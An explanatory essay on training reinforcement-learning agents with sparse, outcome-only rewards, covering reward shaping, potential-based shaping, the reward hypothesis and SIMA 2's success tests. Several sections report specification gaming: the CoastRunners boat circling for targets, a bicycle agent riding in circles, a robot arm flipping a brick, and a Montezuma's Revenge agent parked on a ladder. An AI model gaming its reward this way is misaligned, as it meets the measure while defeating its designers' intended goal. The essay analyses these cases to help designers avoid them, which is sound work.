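# Giving Learned Agents Long-Term, Abstract Goals Through Sparse Rewards

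## Agents, rewards and long-term goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a game or a physics simulation. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then changes the agent's behaviour so that later attempts bring in more reward. A sparse reward is zero almost all the time and nonzero only when the agent reaches the goal or some rare event happens on the way.

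Sparse rewards are hard to learn from. Hare (2019) gave a common reason for using them anyway in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's dissertation from the University of Sheffield. A designer who rewards good behaviour at every step has to know beforehand what good behaviour looks like, and sometimes nobody does. An agent that can learn from sparse rewards spares the designer that work, so designers can set it "more abstract and long term goals". This was Hare's motive rather than a finding, and his experiments used Atari games and classic control problems, whose rewards are built into the software.

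### How reinforcement learning works

In a simple example, an agent starts in one corner of a six-by-five grid maze, with walls between some of the squares and an exit in the opposite corner. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, which here is just the square it occupies. The four *actions* are moves north, south, east and west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The *policy* is the learned rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed. For a maze this small, the policy could be a table with one row per square; for a task with camera images, it is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the exit or a time limit of, say, 100 moves. The agent then goes back to the start.

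The learning algorithm tries to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones usually counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from any step of the episode as a sum of this form:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^n r_n$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the present step, $r_1$ the reward one step later and so on to the last step of the episode, $n$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, usually a number just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead counts for about 0.86 and one that lies 17 steps ahead for about 0.84, so the shorter way out of the maze has the higher return. At $\gamma = 1$ a long ramble to the exit would earn as much as the direct route. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which actions and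 their consequences count, and it depends on both the time limit and the discount factor.

A reward at the exit has to change what the agent does back at the entrance. One common method keeps an estimate $V(s)$, for each square $s$, of the return the agent can expect from there. After every move from $s$ to a neighbouring square $s'$, the algorithm applies the rule

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

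where $r$ is the reward for the move and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose that all the estimates start at zero, that $\eta$ is 0.5, and that reaching the exit pays 1. The first time the agent gets out, the estimate for the square beside the exit goes from 0 to 0.5, and no other estimate changes. The next time the agent comes that way, the square one move further back rises to about 0.25, because its neighbour now has a value. Over many episodes the numbers spread back to the entrance, and a policy that mostly steps towards the higher number walks out of the maze. (It also has to make some random moves, or it may never find a better route than its first.)

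*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. This rule does it one square at a time, while other algorithms use the whole return after the episode ends. If the reward is zero everywhere except at the exit, neither method learns anything useful before the first success. For this rule, that is because the bracket is zero while every reward and every estimate is zero.

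### Sparse and dense rewards in the same maze

Written out, a sparse reward for the maze is

$$R(s, a, s') = 1 \text{ if } s' \text{ is the exit, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $a$ is the action that takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026), in *FlashRFCL*, define the reward for their simulated robots in the same way, with any state that counts as a success in place of the exit.

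A *dense* reward pays at most steps, usually for apparent progress. Let $d(s)$ be the number of moves from $s$ to the exit if there were no walls. Then a dense reward for the maze is

$$R(s, a, s') = d(s) - d(s')$$

which pays 1 for a step that brings the agent nearer and charges 1 for a step away. The agent now gets information from its first move. But the formula contains a guess by the designer, that nearer is better, and in a maze the guess is sometimes wrong. The starting corner is nine moves from the exit by this measure. An agent that gets out collects 9 in all, before discounting, and one that walks into a dead end right beside the exit, with a wall in between, collects 8. Adding a reward for progress to make learning faster is *reward shaping*.

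Definitions of a sparse reward differ slightly. Murphy defines it as one that is zero for almost all states and actions. Hare requires only that most rewards be non-positive, which would include a penalty of 1 for every move until the agent gets out of the maze. That penalty arrives at every step but gives no information about which way to go, so there is some case for counting it as sparse, as Hare's definition does. Murphy's definition is stricter and fits both the robot tasks and the maze.

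### Long-term goals and abstract goals

Hare's phrase combines two properties. A goal is long-term when many actions come before its result. It is abstract when many different situations satisfy it and no single measurement defines it. A goal can have either property without the other.

Reaching a marked spot is a short-term, concrete goal. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on a game-playing agent, gives "Go to the campfire" as an example of the basic instructions that the team's earlier agent could follow. The distance between the agent and the fire is enough to determine whether the agent has arrived. The goal would take longer to reach if the fire were on the far side of the map, but it would be no more abstract.

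Choi and colleagues tested their method on 14 tasks, including lifting a cube with a robot arm, which takes a few seconds. This goal meets half of the definition of abstract, because many arrangements of arm, gripper and cube would count as success. It fails the other half, because a program can check the cube's height and whether the arm is holding it still.

The third goal is to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which the player digs up blocks and builds with them. Diamonds lie deep underground and only an iron pickaxe or better can mine them, so the player must first make wooden and stone tools. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, counted the mouse and keyboard actions needed for the early steps, at 20 actions a second. Gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A proficient player needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table and about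 2,790 to make stone tools. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, which comes to 24,000 actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, give a figure of over 20,000.

These figures are rough. Baker and colleagues give 24,000 for a diamond pickaxe, which needs more than one diamond and some further crafting. They treat that figure as a lower bound on the median, because fewer than half of their players made the pickaxe within 20 minutes. The order of magnitude is still reliable enough to show that getting a diamond is a very long-term goal. It is barely abstract, though, because any world and any route will do, and success depends only on the number of diamonds in the player's inventory.

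Building a house that suits its village is a shorter task than obtaining a diamond, but its reward is harder to specify. It was one of four tasks in BASALT, a competition for Minecraft agents held in 2021 and 2022. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) gives the official wording, which asks for a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate location, "without harming the village in the process". The agent had 12 minutes, or 14,400 steps, and no reward function. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues ran the 2022 competition and chose its tasks because their rewards are hard to specify. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), they contrast these tasks with the "crisply-defined" task of earlier diamond contests.

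*BEDD* (2023), a dataset built from the competition, reproduces the questions that the organisers put to human judges, which show why the house is hard to specify. The judges watched videos of two players and said whether either had harmed the village, which had chosen the better location, whose structure seemed most like a house, whose better matched the style of the village, and whose looked better. A program could check for walls, a roof and a door, but a windowless box in the wrong material would pass. Harm is also hard to judge from the finished house alone, because the judge has to know what the village looked like before. Murphy similarly points out that for Minecraft goals such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool, a single state, or a single step between states, may not show whether the agent has achieved the goal.

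Rewards for long-term goals are hard to find and hard to trace back to the actions that earned them, even when the test for success is simple. With abstract goals, the difficulty is writing a test for success, even for a task that takes only a few minutes.

### Simulated 3D tasks

All four goals are set in simulated three-dimensional worlds, which are mainly games and robot simulators. In a game, the agent usually has the same view and controls as a human player. SIMA 2, for example, receives 720p video frames and responds with mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of 96 keyboard keys. It has no access to the game's internal state. In a robot simulator, a physics engine computes how bodies move and collide, and the agent controls the robot's joints or the position of its hand. The agent may observe camera images, or just the positions of the objects and the angles of the joints.

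First-person images give only a partial view, and this changes the problem more than the third dimension does. The agent in the thirty-square maze had its exact location, but an agent with a camera has only what is in front of it. As Murphy notes, an image of a door could come from many different places, each calling for a different action. So the policy needs some memory, either a stack of recent frames or a network that carries information from step to step. Memorising one route doesn't help in Minecraft, where every episode can take place in a new, randomly generated world.

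Researchers use simulations mainly because reinforcement learning needs so much practice. Hare points out that many algorithms need millions of examples to learn a task, and that a simulation can run faster than real time and in many copies at once. Baker and colleagues trained one of their agents for about 1.3 million episodes, or some 14 billion frames, which is about 22 years of play at the game's normal speed.

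Training robots in simulation now takes much less time. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026), a survey of one simulator, calls simulation "a core infrastructure for robotics research". *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a related framework, credits simulators that run on graphics processors with cutting training from days to hours on consumer hardware. Nvidia makes both products and employs one of the survey's four authors, but similarly fast training has been reported with other software. Choi and colleagues used a different set of simulated tasks and Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards. Within an hour, their method reached an average success rate near 100% across the 14 tasks. It learned from sparse rewards and one recorded demonstration of each task.

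Failure in a simulation is also harmless. A policy early in training is close to random, and Hafner and colleagues observe that letting a partly trained robot act in the physical world is often unsafe. A simulated arm can knock the cube off the table a million times, and each time the program can put the cube back anywhere. The program can also start the simulation from any moment in the middle of a task, which nobody can do with a physical workshop. Choi and colleagues rely on this to start their first episodes from states near the end of the demonstration, where success is a few actions away, and they move the starting point backwards as the policy improves.

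Finally, a simulator contains exact facts that the agent need not receive, such as the height of the cube or the contents of an inventory. The *success test*, which decides whether the agent has reached the goal and should receive the reward, can often read those facts directly. A real kitchen or building site does not offer this convenience.

### The order of the work

Older game research could often take its reward from the game's score, but open-world games have no score for most of the things a person might want done in them, so the goal has to come from outside the simulator. The SIMA Team write that until recently the field "largely sidestepped" which goal an agent should pursue and how to determine its progress.

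A designer who starts with a goal makes decisions in order, because each depends on the one before. The first is what to reward, which in the diamond task is having a diamond rather than digging in a promising way. The next is how to test for success, which may take a line of code for the diamond and a panel of judges for the village house. From the test, the designer can work out when an episode can end in success, and so how long the horizon must be. The agent then has to reach the reward at least once, since the rule in the maze changed nothing until that happened, and over 24,000 actions it will not get there by luck alone. After training, the designer still has to check which goal the agent has learned. If the exit was in the north-east corner of every training maze, a policy that just heads north-east may have earned the full reward every time.

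## Why reward only the outcome

A designer usually knows what the finished job looks like but is much less certain of the best way to get there, which is often what training is supposed to find. Hare warns that if the designer rewards a particular way and has guessed wrong, the agent may behave badly or not work at all. With a sparse reward, the designer only has to define success, as Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Keeping Your Distance*.

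A reward can define a task, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task, a distinction that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work. A sparse reward only defines the task. A reward for progress is meant to do both with one number, but this fails when the agent can get more reward from the bread crumbs than from the task.

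The case for rewarding only the outcome gets stronger as goals become longer-term and more abstract. A designer who rewards progress towards a diamond has to guess how much each of many intermediate steps matters. For a house that suits its village, it isn't even clear which steps to reward. Rewarding each block placed would lead the agent to pile up blocks instead of building a suitable house.

### Rewards for progress that went wrong

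In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward as it approached the goal and losing none as it moved away.

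Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a similar result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, a player is meant to finish a boat race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

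The targets were part of the game's own scoring system, and the OpenAI researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article on agents that exploit the wording of their objective, calls the targets a shaping reward. This is only partly right, because the game already included them. The researchers' mistake was to reward a measure of progress instead of the outcome, which a designer can do without adding any shaping.

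The third case is a robot arm in a physics simulator. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted the arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. While designing rewards for the intermediate steps, they ran into several unexpected failures:

- The rewards for reaching and grasping taught the arm a grip that was no use for stacking.
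- The arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.
- The arm flipped the brick over, because the program measured the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward in the last case depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is easy to raise by turning the brick upside down. They use the same case to show that outcomes are also hard to specify. "The bottom face is high" is a bad description of a stacked brick, whether the program gives the reward at every step or once at the end. A better test would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. If only the outcome is rewarded, the designer doesn't have to guess at the method, but can still describe the outcome wrongly.

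### What a repeatable bonus is worth

The circling agents had not failed to learn. Circling really did pay more, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the designer of the grid maze puts a checkpoint on one square, pays 1 every time the agent enters it, and pays 10 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode. The agent can step off the checkpoint and back on again, so it can collect the bonus every two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the first bonus at the present step, the return from doing this for ever is

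$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50$$

The exit is worth at most 10, and less when the agent is further away. A time limit of 100 moves doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still collect a total reward of about 32 from bonuses, and it passes 10 with the twelfth bonus.

The designer could raise the reward at the exit to 60. That works when the exit is close, but from 30 steps away a reward of 60 is worth only about 44, and the loop is again worth more. To set the rewards correctly, the designer would need to know how long the route is, which is the kind of knowledge a sparse reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

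### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to pay for progress without creating such loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look more promising. On each move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

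The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. If the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and every other square has a potential of 0, stepping onto the checkpoint now earns a reward of $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$. Stepping off gives $0.99 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which is discounted to $-0.99$ because it comes one step later. Each trip on and off therefore adds up to zero, however often the agent repeats it.

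The same thing happens on any path. Over $n$ steps through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the episode finishes in a state of potential zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The total is the same if the episode never finishes, provided that the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, because $\gamma^n$ then shrinks towards zero. In both cases the agent's choices do not affect the total, so the shaping cannot make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

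The theorem is that a policy is optimal under the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal under the original reward. Klassen (2016) goes through the proof using action values in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The shaping reward changes this to $Q^*(s, a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. The same subtraction applies to the values of every other policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

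The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state and that the shaping reward use the same discount factor as the return. If $\gamma$ is 1, every policy must also eventually end the episode, and the end state must have zero potential. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any shaping reward without this form may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

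The theorem's condition on how episodes end is easy to miss. The dense reward for the maze, $d(s) - d(s')$, already has the right form, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi(s) = -d(s)$. Yet an agent that walked into the dead end beside the exit collected 8, almost as much as the 9 for getting out. The totals differ because the time limit stopped the episode in a square with a potential of $-1$. To satisfy the theorem, the program has to treat running out of time as a move to an end state of potential zero. This gives the agent the missing 1, which seems odd as a reward for running out of time. Both agents then get 9 from the shaping, and only the sparse reward at the exit separates them.

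The designer still has to choose $\Phi$. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the return that the best policy would get from each state. This would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew $V^*$ would have little need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent crossed a grid in which each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The experimenters estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals could reduce learning time substantially.

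Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial action values include the potential. So the potential acts as a first guess, which experience can correct. A good potential may therefore not help much if the learner's own initial action values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise that the benefit depends on those values and on the size of the ordinary rewards.

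Preserving the best policy also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. Trott and colleagues tested a different kind of shaping, in which an agent that missed the goal received a penalty equal to its final distance from the goal. Reaching the goal was still the best possible result, but in a two-dimensional maze, agents got stuck at places a short straight-line distance from the goal, and none reached it in five runs. Two methods that learned from the sparse reward rarely reached it. The method that succeeded in all five runs made pairs of attempts from the same start and used the place where one attempt ended as a place for the other to avoid.

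Engineers often use simpler shaping rewards that the theorem's guarantee does not cover. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have come from these simpler rewards, and that most studies of potential-based rewards used grid worlds or other small systems.

### When means become ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a slight error in a progress reward can lead to the worst possible result, even if the reward for the real goal stays in place and is much larger. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which matter because of what they lead to. For someone who eats vegetables for their health, eating vegetables is an instrumental goal. An assistant that mistakes it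 for a terminal goal will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and takes the agent to a stepping stone, where the reward is $-1$. There the agent can stay, or it can move on to the goal, which pays a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move, and its average reward per step is

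$$\frac{\epsilon\,(M - 1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.97. Now suppose the designer changes the reward at the stepping stone from $-1$ to $M/20 = 5$, because reaching it is a good sign, and leaves the reward at the goal at 100. Moving on to the goal each time now averages about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone gives 5 per step. The optimal agent therefore stays there forever. Under the true reward, it gets $-1$ at every step, which is the worst any policy can do.

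In the theorem, the faulty reward is a blend of the true reward and the optimal value, $(1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V^*$, up to a change of scale and a constant. For any $\beta > 0$, however small, the optimal policy under this reward ends up on the stepping stone once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. By contrast, $V^*$ is the ideal potential in the shaping theorem, where the added reward is the *change* in value on each move and is harmless. If the agent instead gets even a little of the value itself for every step it spends in a state, it may never leave.

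Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states lead to high rewards and are easy to visit often, but have rewards well below the average. Many long-term goals seem to have both properties. An episode usually ends at the goal, so the agent can reach it only once, while the steps on the way are laborious and can be repeated.

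The theorem covers only the three-state example. The paper leaves a general version to future work and says its exact definition of the blend is probably too strict for real settings. It also cites a real case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier researchers had trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to get to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high for being in a promising position. Human feedback easily produces such rewards because people comparing two short clips of play tend to prefer the one that seems to be leading towards success, and the usual learning method treats that preference as a reward for what the clip already shows.

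### Evidence in favour of paying for progress

The Lego experiments also contain some of the best evidence against relying on sparse rewards. Popov and colleagues trained the arm on the full stacking task with four different rewards. With the sparse reward, given only for stacked bricks, the arm learned nothing. When they added a reward for grasping, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. With a further reward for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but never got beyond grasping. The arm learned to stack only when they also rewarded it for bringing its hand closer to the first brick, and then that brick closer to the second.

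None of these extra rewards had the safe form. At every step, the arm received a reward for the state it was in: 0.125 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for a finished stack. It therefore gained more by finishing the stack than by holding the brick forever, though the failures during the design work show how easily such rewards can go wrong.

Popov and colleagues then kept the sparse reward and changed where the episodes began. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper was not enough. Next, they started each episode at a random point along an attempt by an arm that could already do the task. With these starts and only the sparse reward, every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. However, this method needs a working policy or a person who can demonstrate the task.

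In a more recent comparison, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants with software tools, then writes an itinerary. A program checks whether the plan makes sense, for example that it contains no invented facts, and whether it meets hard constraints such as the budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

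The sparse reward gave credit only for complete success. The semi-sparse reward also gave credit for passing all the checks in either group, and the dense reward added partial credit for each check passed. A fourth scheme began with the dense reward and switched to the sparse one during training. Everything else was the same, including a first stage where the models imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. The table's last column gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that were not part of the training.

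| Reward | 1.5B success | 3B success | 7B success | 7B, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Dense, then sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

The sparse reward never came first at any model size, so Wu and colleagues conclude that purely sparse rewards are suboptimal. But it was only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points behind the best, and it beat the dense reward in the smallest model. With 1,000 test queries and one result for each combination, chance could account for differences of a point or two. The rewards differed more on other tasks. The dense reward made the 7-billion-parameter model about five points worse at answering questions than it had been after imitation, while the semi-sparse reward made it slightly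 better.

The experiment is also a mild test of the argument for sparse rewards, because none of the four schemes included a guess about method that the agent could exploit. All four gave their reward at the end of the attempt, based only on the finished plan. Even the dense reward gave partial credit for the outcome, not for searching in a particular way.

Imitation had also removed much of the difficulty. Before it, the models succeeded on at most 0.1% of the queries, so a sparse reward would have had almost nothing to reinforce. In a related test, Wu and colleagues made successes rarer by training the 3-billion-parameter model on hard queries only, using the scheme that moved from dense to sparse rewards. It reached 25.9%, against 49.9% with a mixture of easy, medium and hard queries.

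### Can every goal be a reward?

So far the argument depends on the assumption that some reward expresses the designer's goal, and that the only problem is to choose it well. Richard Sutton states this assumption explicitly in his *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

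One of their examples has two states and two actions. The designer considers every policy equally acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Imagine a robot that passes through two rooms and may leave either door open, but not both. If leaving the door open earns the same reward as shutting it in each room, then leaving both open earns as much as any other policy. A slightly higher reward for shutting each door would rank the forbidden policy last, but the three acceptable policies would no longer be equal. The problem goes away if the state records whether the first door is open.

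This kind of failure is easy to detect in small environments. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that take a task and an environment and either find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. The algorithms need a complete description of the environment, which nobody has for a game like Minecraft.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are complete sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard ones from the theory of expected utility:

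- *Completeness*: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences do not go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third possibility into both options does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. Roughly, adding the same experience to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it. Past events therefore cannot change which future is better. The discount factor may vary with what has just happened.

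Some goals break the fifth axiom because success depends on what the agent did earlier. Bowling and colleagues show that the other four are enough for a reward to express a goal if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is then the change in the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. If the episode ends and there is no discounting, the designer can instead give the entire reward at the end. So a sparse reward based on a review of the entire episode can express any goal that satisfies the four standard axioms.

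A designer's wishes may not satisfy even the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose the designer prefers a fine house to no house, but thinks no improvement in the house could justify any risk of wrecking the village. Continuity requires some gamble between a fine house and a wrecked village to be exactly as good as leaving the village alone, and for this designer no such gamble exists. A sparse reward that pays 1 for a good house in an unharmed village would not express the wish either, because it would rank a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise wrecks the village above one that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise builds nothing.

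*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of goals that cause this problem: goals with several objectives, goals that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

### Choosing between sparse, milestone and shaped rewards

These results suggest that a designer can start with the sparse reward and count how often the starting policy succeeds. If it succeeds now and then, as the language models did after imitation, the sparse reward is probably enough, and it doesn't build in guesses about how to reach the goal. If the policy never succeeds, the designer can next change where episodes begin or what the agent learns beforehand, since neither changes the goal.

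A *milestone reward* is the next choice when every route to the goal includes known steps, such as getting an iron pickaxe before mining a diamond. The agent should receive each milestone's reward only once per episode, so that it can't loop to collect more. In the maze with an exit worth 10, a one-time reward of 1 at a checkpoint could still lead the agent into a detour of about ten steps, but it could not keep the agent from the exit forever. The milestones together should also be worth much less than the goal, or an agent may collect them safely and not try for the goal.

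Shaping suits tasks where the designer has a plausible estimate of how close each state is to success. The designer should use that estimate as a potential and set it to zero wherever an episode ends, including at the time limit. If only an ordinary progress reward will work, as with the Lego arm, the designer should calculate how much reward the agent could collect by repeating the best loop and compare that with the reward for reaching the goal. Whatever reward the agent trains on, the designer should judge it by its sparse success rate.

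## Writing the success test as a program

When the simulator or the screen shows the relevant facts, the success test can be a short program.

### Goal sets

The simplest test works like the exit of the maze: it pays 1 when the agent reaches any state in a set $G$ of successful states, and 0 otherwise. For "Go to the campfire", the designer could define

$$G = \{\, s : \lVert x(s) - x_{\text{fire}} \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

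where $x(s)$ is the agent's position, $x_{\text{fire}}$ is the position of the fire and $\varepsilon$ is the *tolerance*, the greatest distance that still counts as being there. On open ground, raising the tolerance from 2 metres to 4 quadruples the area that counts, so an untrained agent stumbles on the reward more often. But the larger circle may take in a spot behind a wall, where the agent can't get to the fire.

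An agent that runs past the fire without stopping also passes this test. The designer can require it to stay for three seconds, which is 60 steps at 20 steps a second. The program then has to count steps, so the reward no longer depends only on the current state.

The designer also has to decide what happens after success. If the episode continues and the program gives a reward of 1 at every step near the fire, staying there forever earns a total of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. That suits "Wait by the campfire". For "Go to the campfire", one reward is enough, and the easiest way to prevent a second is to end the episode. But then the agent never experiences what comes after success, so it doesn't learn to stop.

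A time limit changes the goal from reaching the fire to reaching it within a certain number of steps. It can also change the size of the reward. Leung, Shen and colleagues, in *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a reward that shrinks with the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal:

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{n_{\text{steps}}}{n_{\text{max}}}$$

A 50-step route earns a reward of 0.55 when the limit is 100 steps and 0.775 when it is 200, so a higher limit also weakens the preference for speed.

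Human attempts are a sensible guide for setting the time limit. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of survival tasks in 3D worlds, set its training limits so that 98% of human attempts fell within them, and let the agent observe how many frames it had left. Some limits in *SIMA 2* were as short as three seconds, and even experienced players often ran out of time because of inattention, network delays or fiddly controls. A test with such a tight limit partly measures reaction time, so the SIMA Team also reported human scores without the limit.

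### How SIMA 2's tests read the world

In research environments such as Playhouse, a simulated house, the program that tests SIMA 2 reads the simulator's internal state. For the task "Lift the cube", it can check the cube's position, and for "Gather wood", it can check whether the agent has acquired wood.

Commercial games rarely expose this information, so the SIMA Team wrote programs that read text on the screen or check the colours of pixels or which keys and mouse buttons the agent used. Many games show messages about events in pop-ups and menus, so a program can test whether the agent collected wood by looking for the message that says so. Each program has to be written by hand but is then easy to run many times.

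These programs can detect only what the game displays. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the report on the team's earlier agent, gives "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" as an example of an instruction that may not correspond to any goal state the environment records. That project relied on screen text mainly in No Man's Sky and Valheim, which display a lot of it. The team used human raters where no program was adequate.

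For SIMA 2, the team made the tests stricter in three ways. One of them requires the text, where applicable, to stay on the screen for several seconds. Under the old rule, an agent pressing keys at random could pass a task such as "open the exosuit menu" by opening the menu for an instant. An agent that keeps the menu open is more likely to have meant to open it.

Some tasks limit how many actions the agent can take after it succeeds. Without this limit, an agent that chops at everything will eventually pass "collect wood", even if it never notices that it has finished. Stopping also matters when the agent is in use, because an agent that keeps going may spoil its work before the next instruction arrives. The team's training data included examples in which the agent stays still after completing a task.

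The team also added many more chains of tasks. The agent gets each instruction after completing the previous task, and passes only if it completes them all. Testing tasks separately can miss cases where an agent finishes one task in a position from which it can't do the next. Chains are also much harder, since an agent with an independent 80% chance of success at each step would complete a chain of five only 33% of the time. SIMA 1 scored lower on the new tests than on the original ones.

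The 2024 tests already had some safeguards. Many research tasks included distractor objects, and an agent that touched one failed immediately, even if it went on to complete the task. Others interrupted the agent with a new instruction to see whether it would switch. The team also warned that an agent can guess the task from the scene. If it finds a knife, a carrot and a cutting board, it may cut the carrot without using the instruction. Ideally, a test uses several different instructions with the same starting state.

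The SIMA Team describe the three newer changes as improvements to evaluation. The same strictness matters even more in a training reward, because training reinforces whatever behaviour led to a false success.

### Collecting tasks for training

Each *verifiable task* in SIMA 2's reinforcement learning had a starting game state, a written instruction and a verification function. After learning to play by imitating people, the agent attempted these tasks and received a reward for completing them or for correctly answering a question about the game. Some tasks added shaped rewards to make the agent follow instructions better, so the rewards were not purely sparse.

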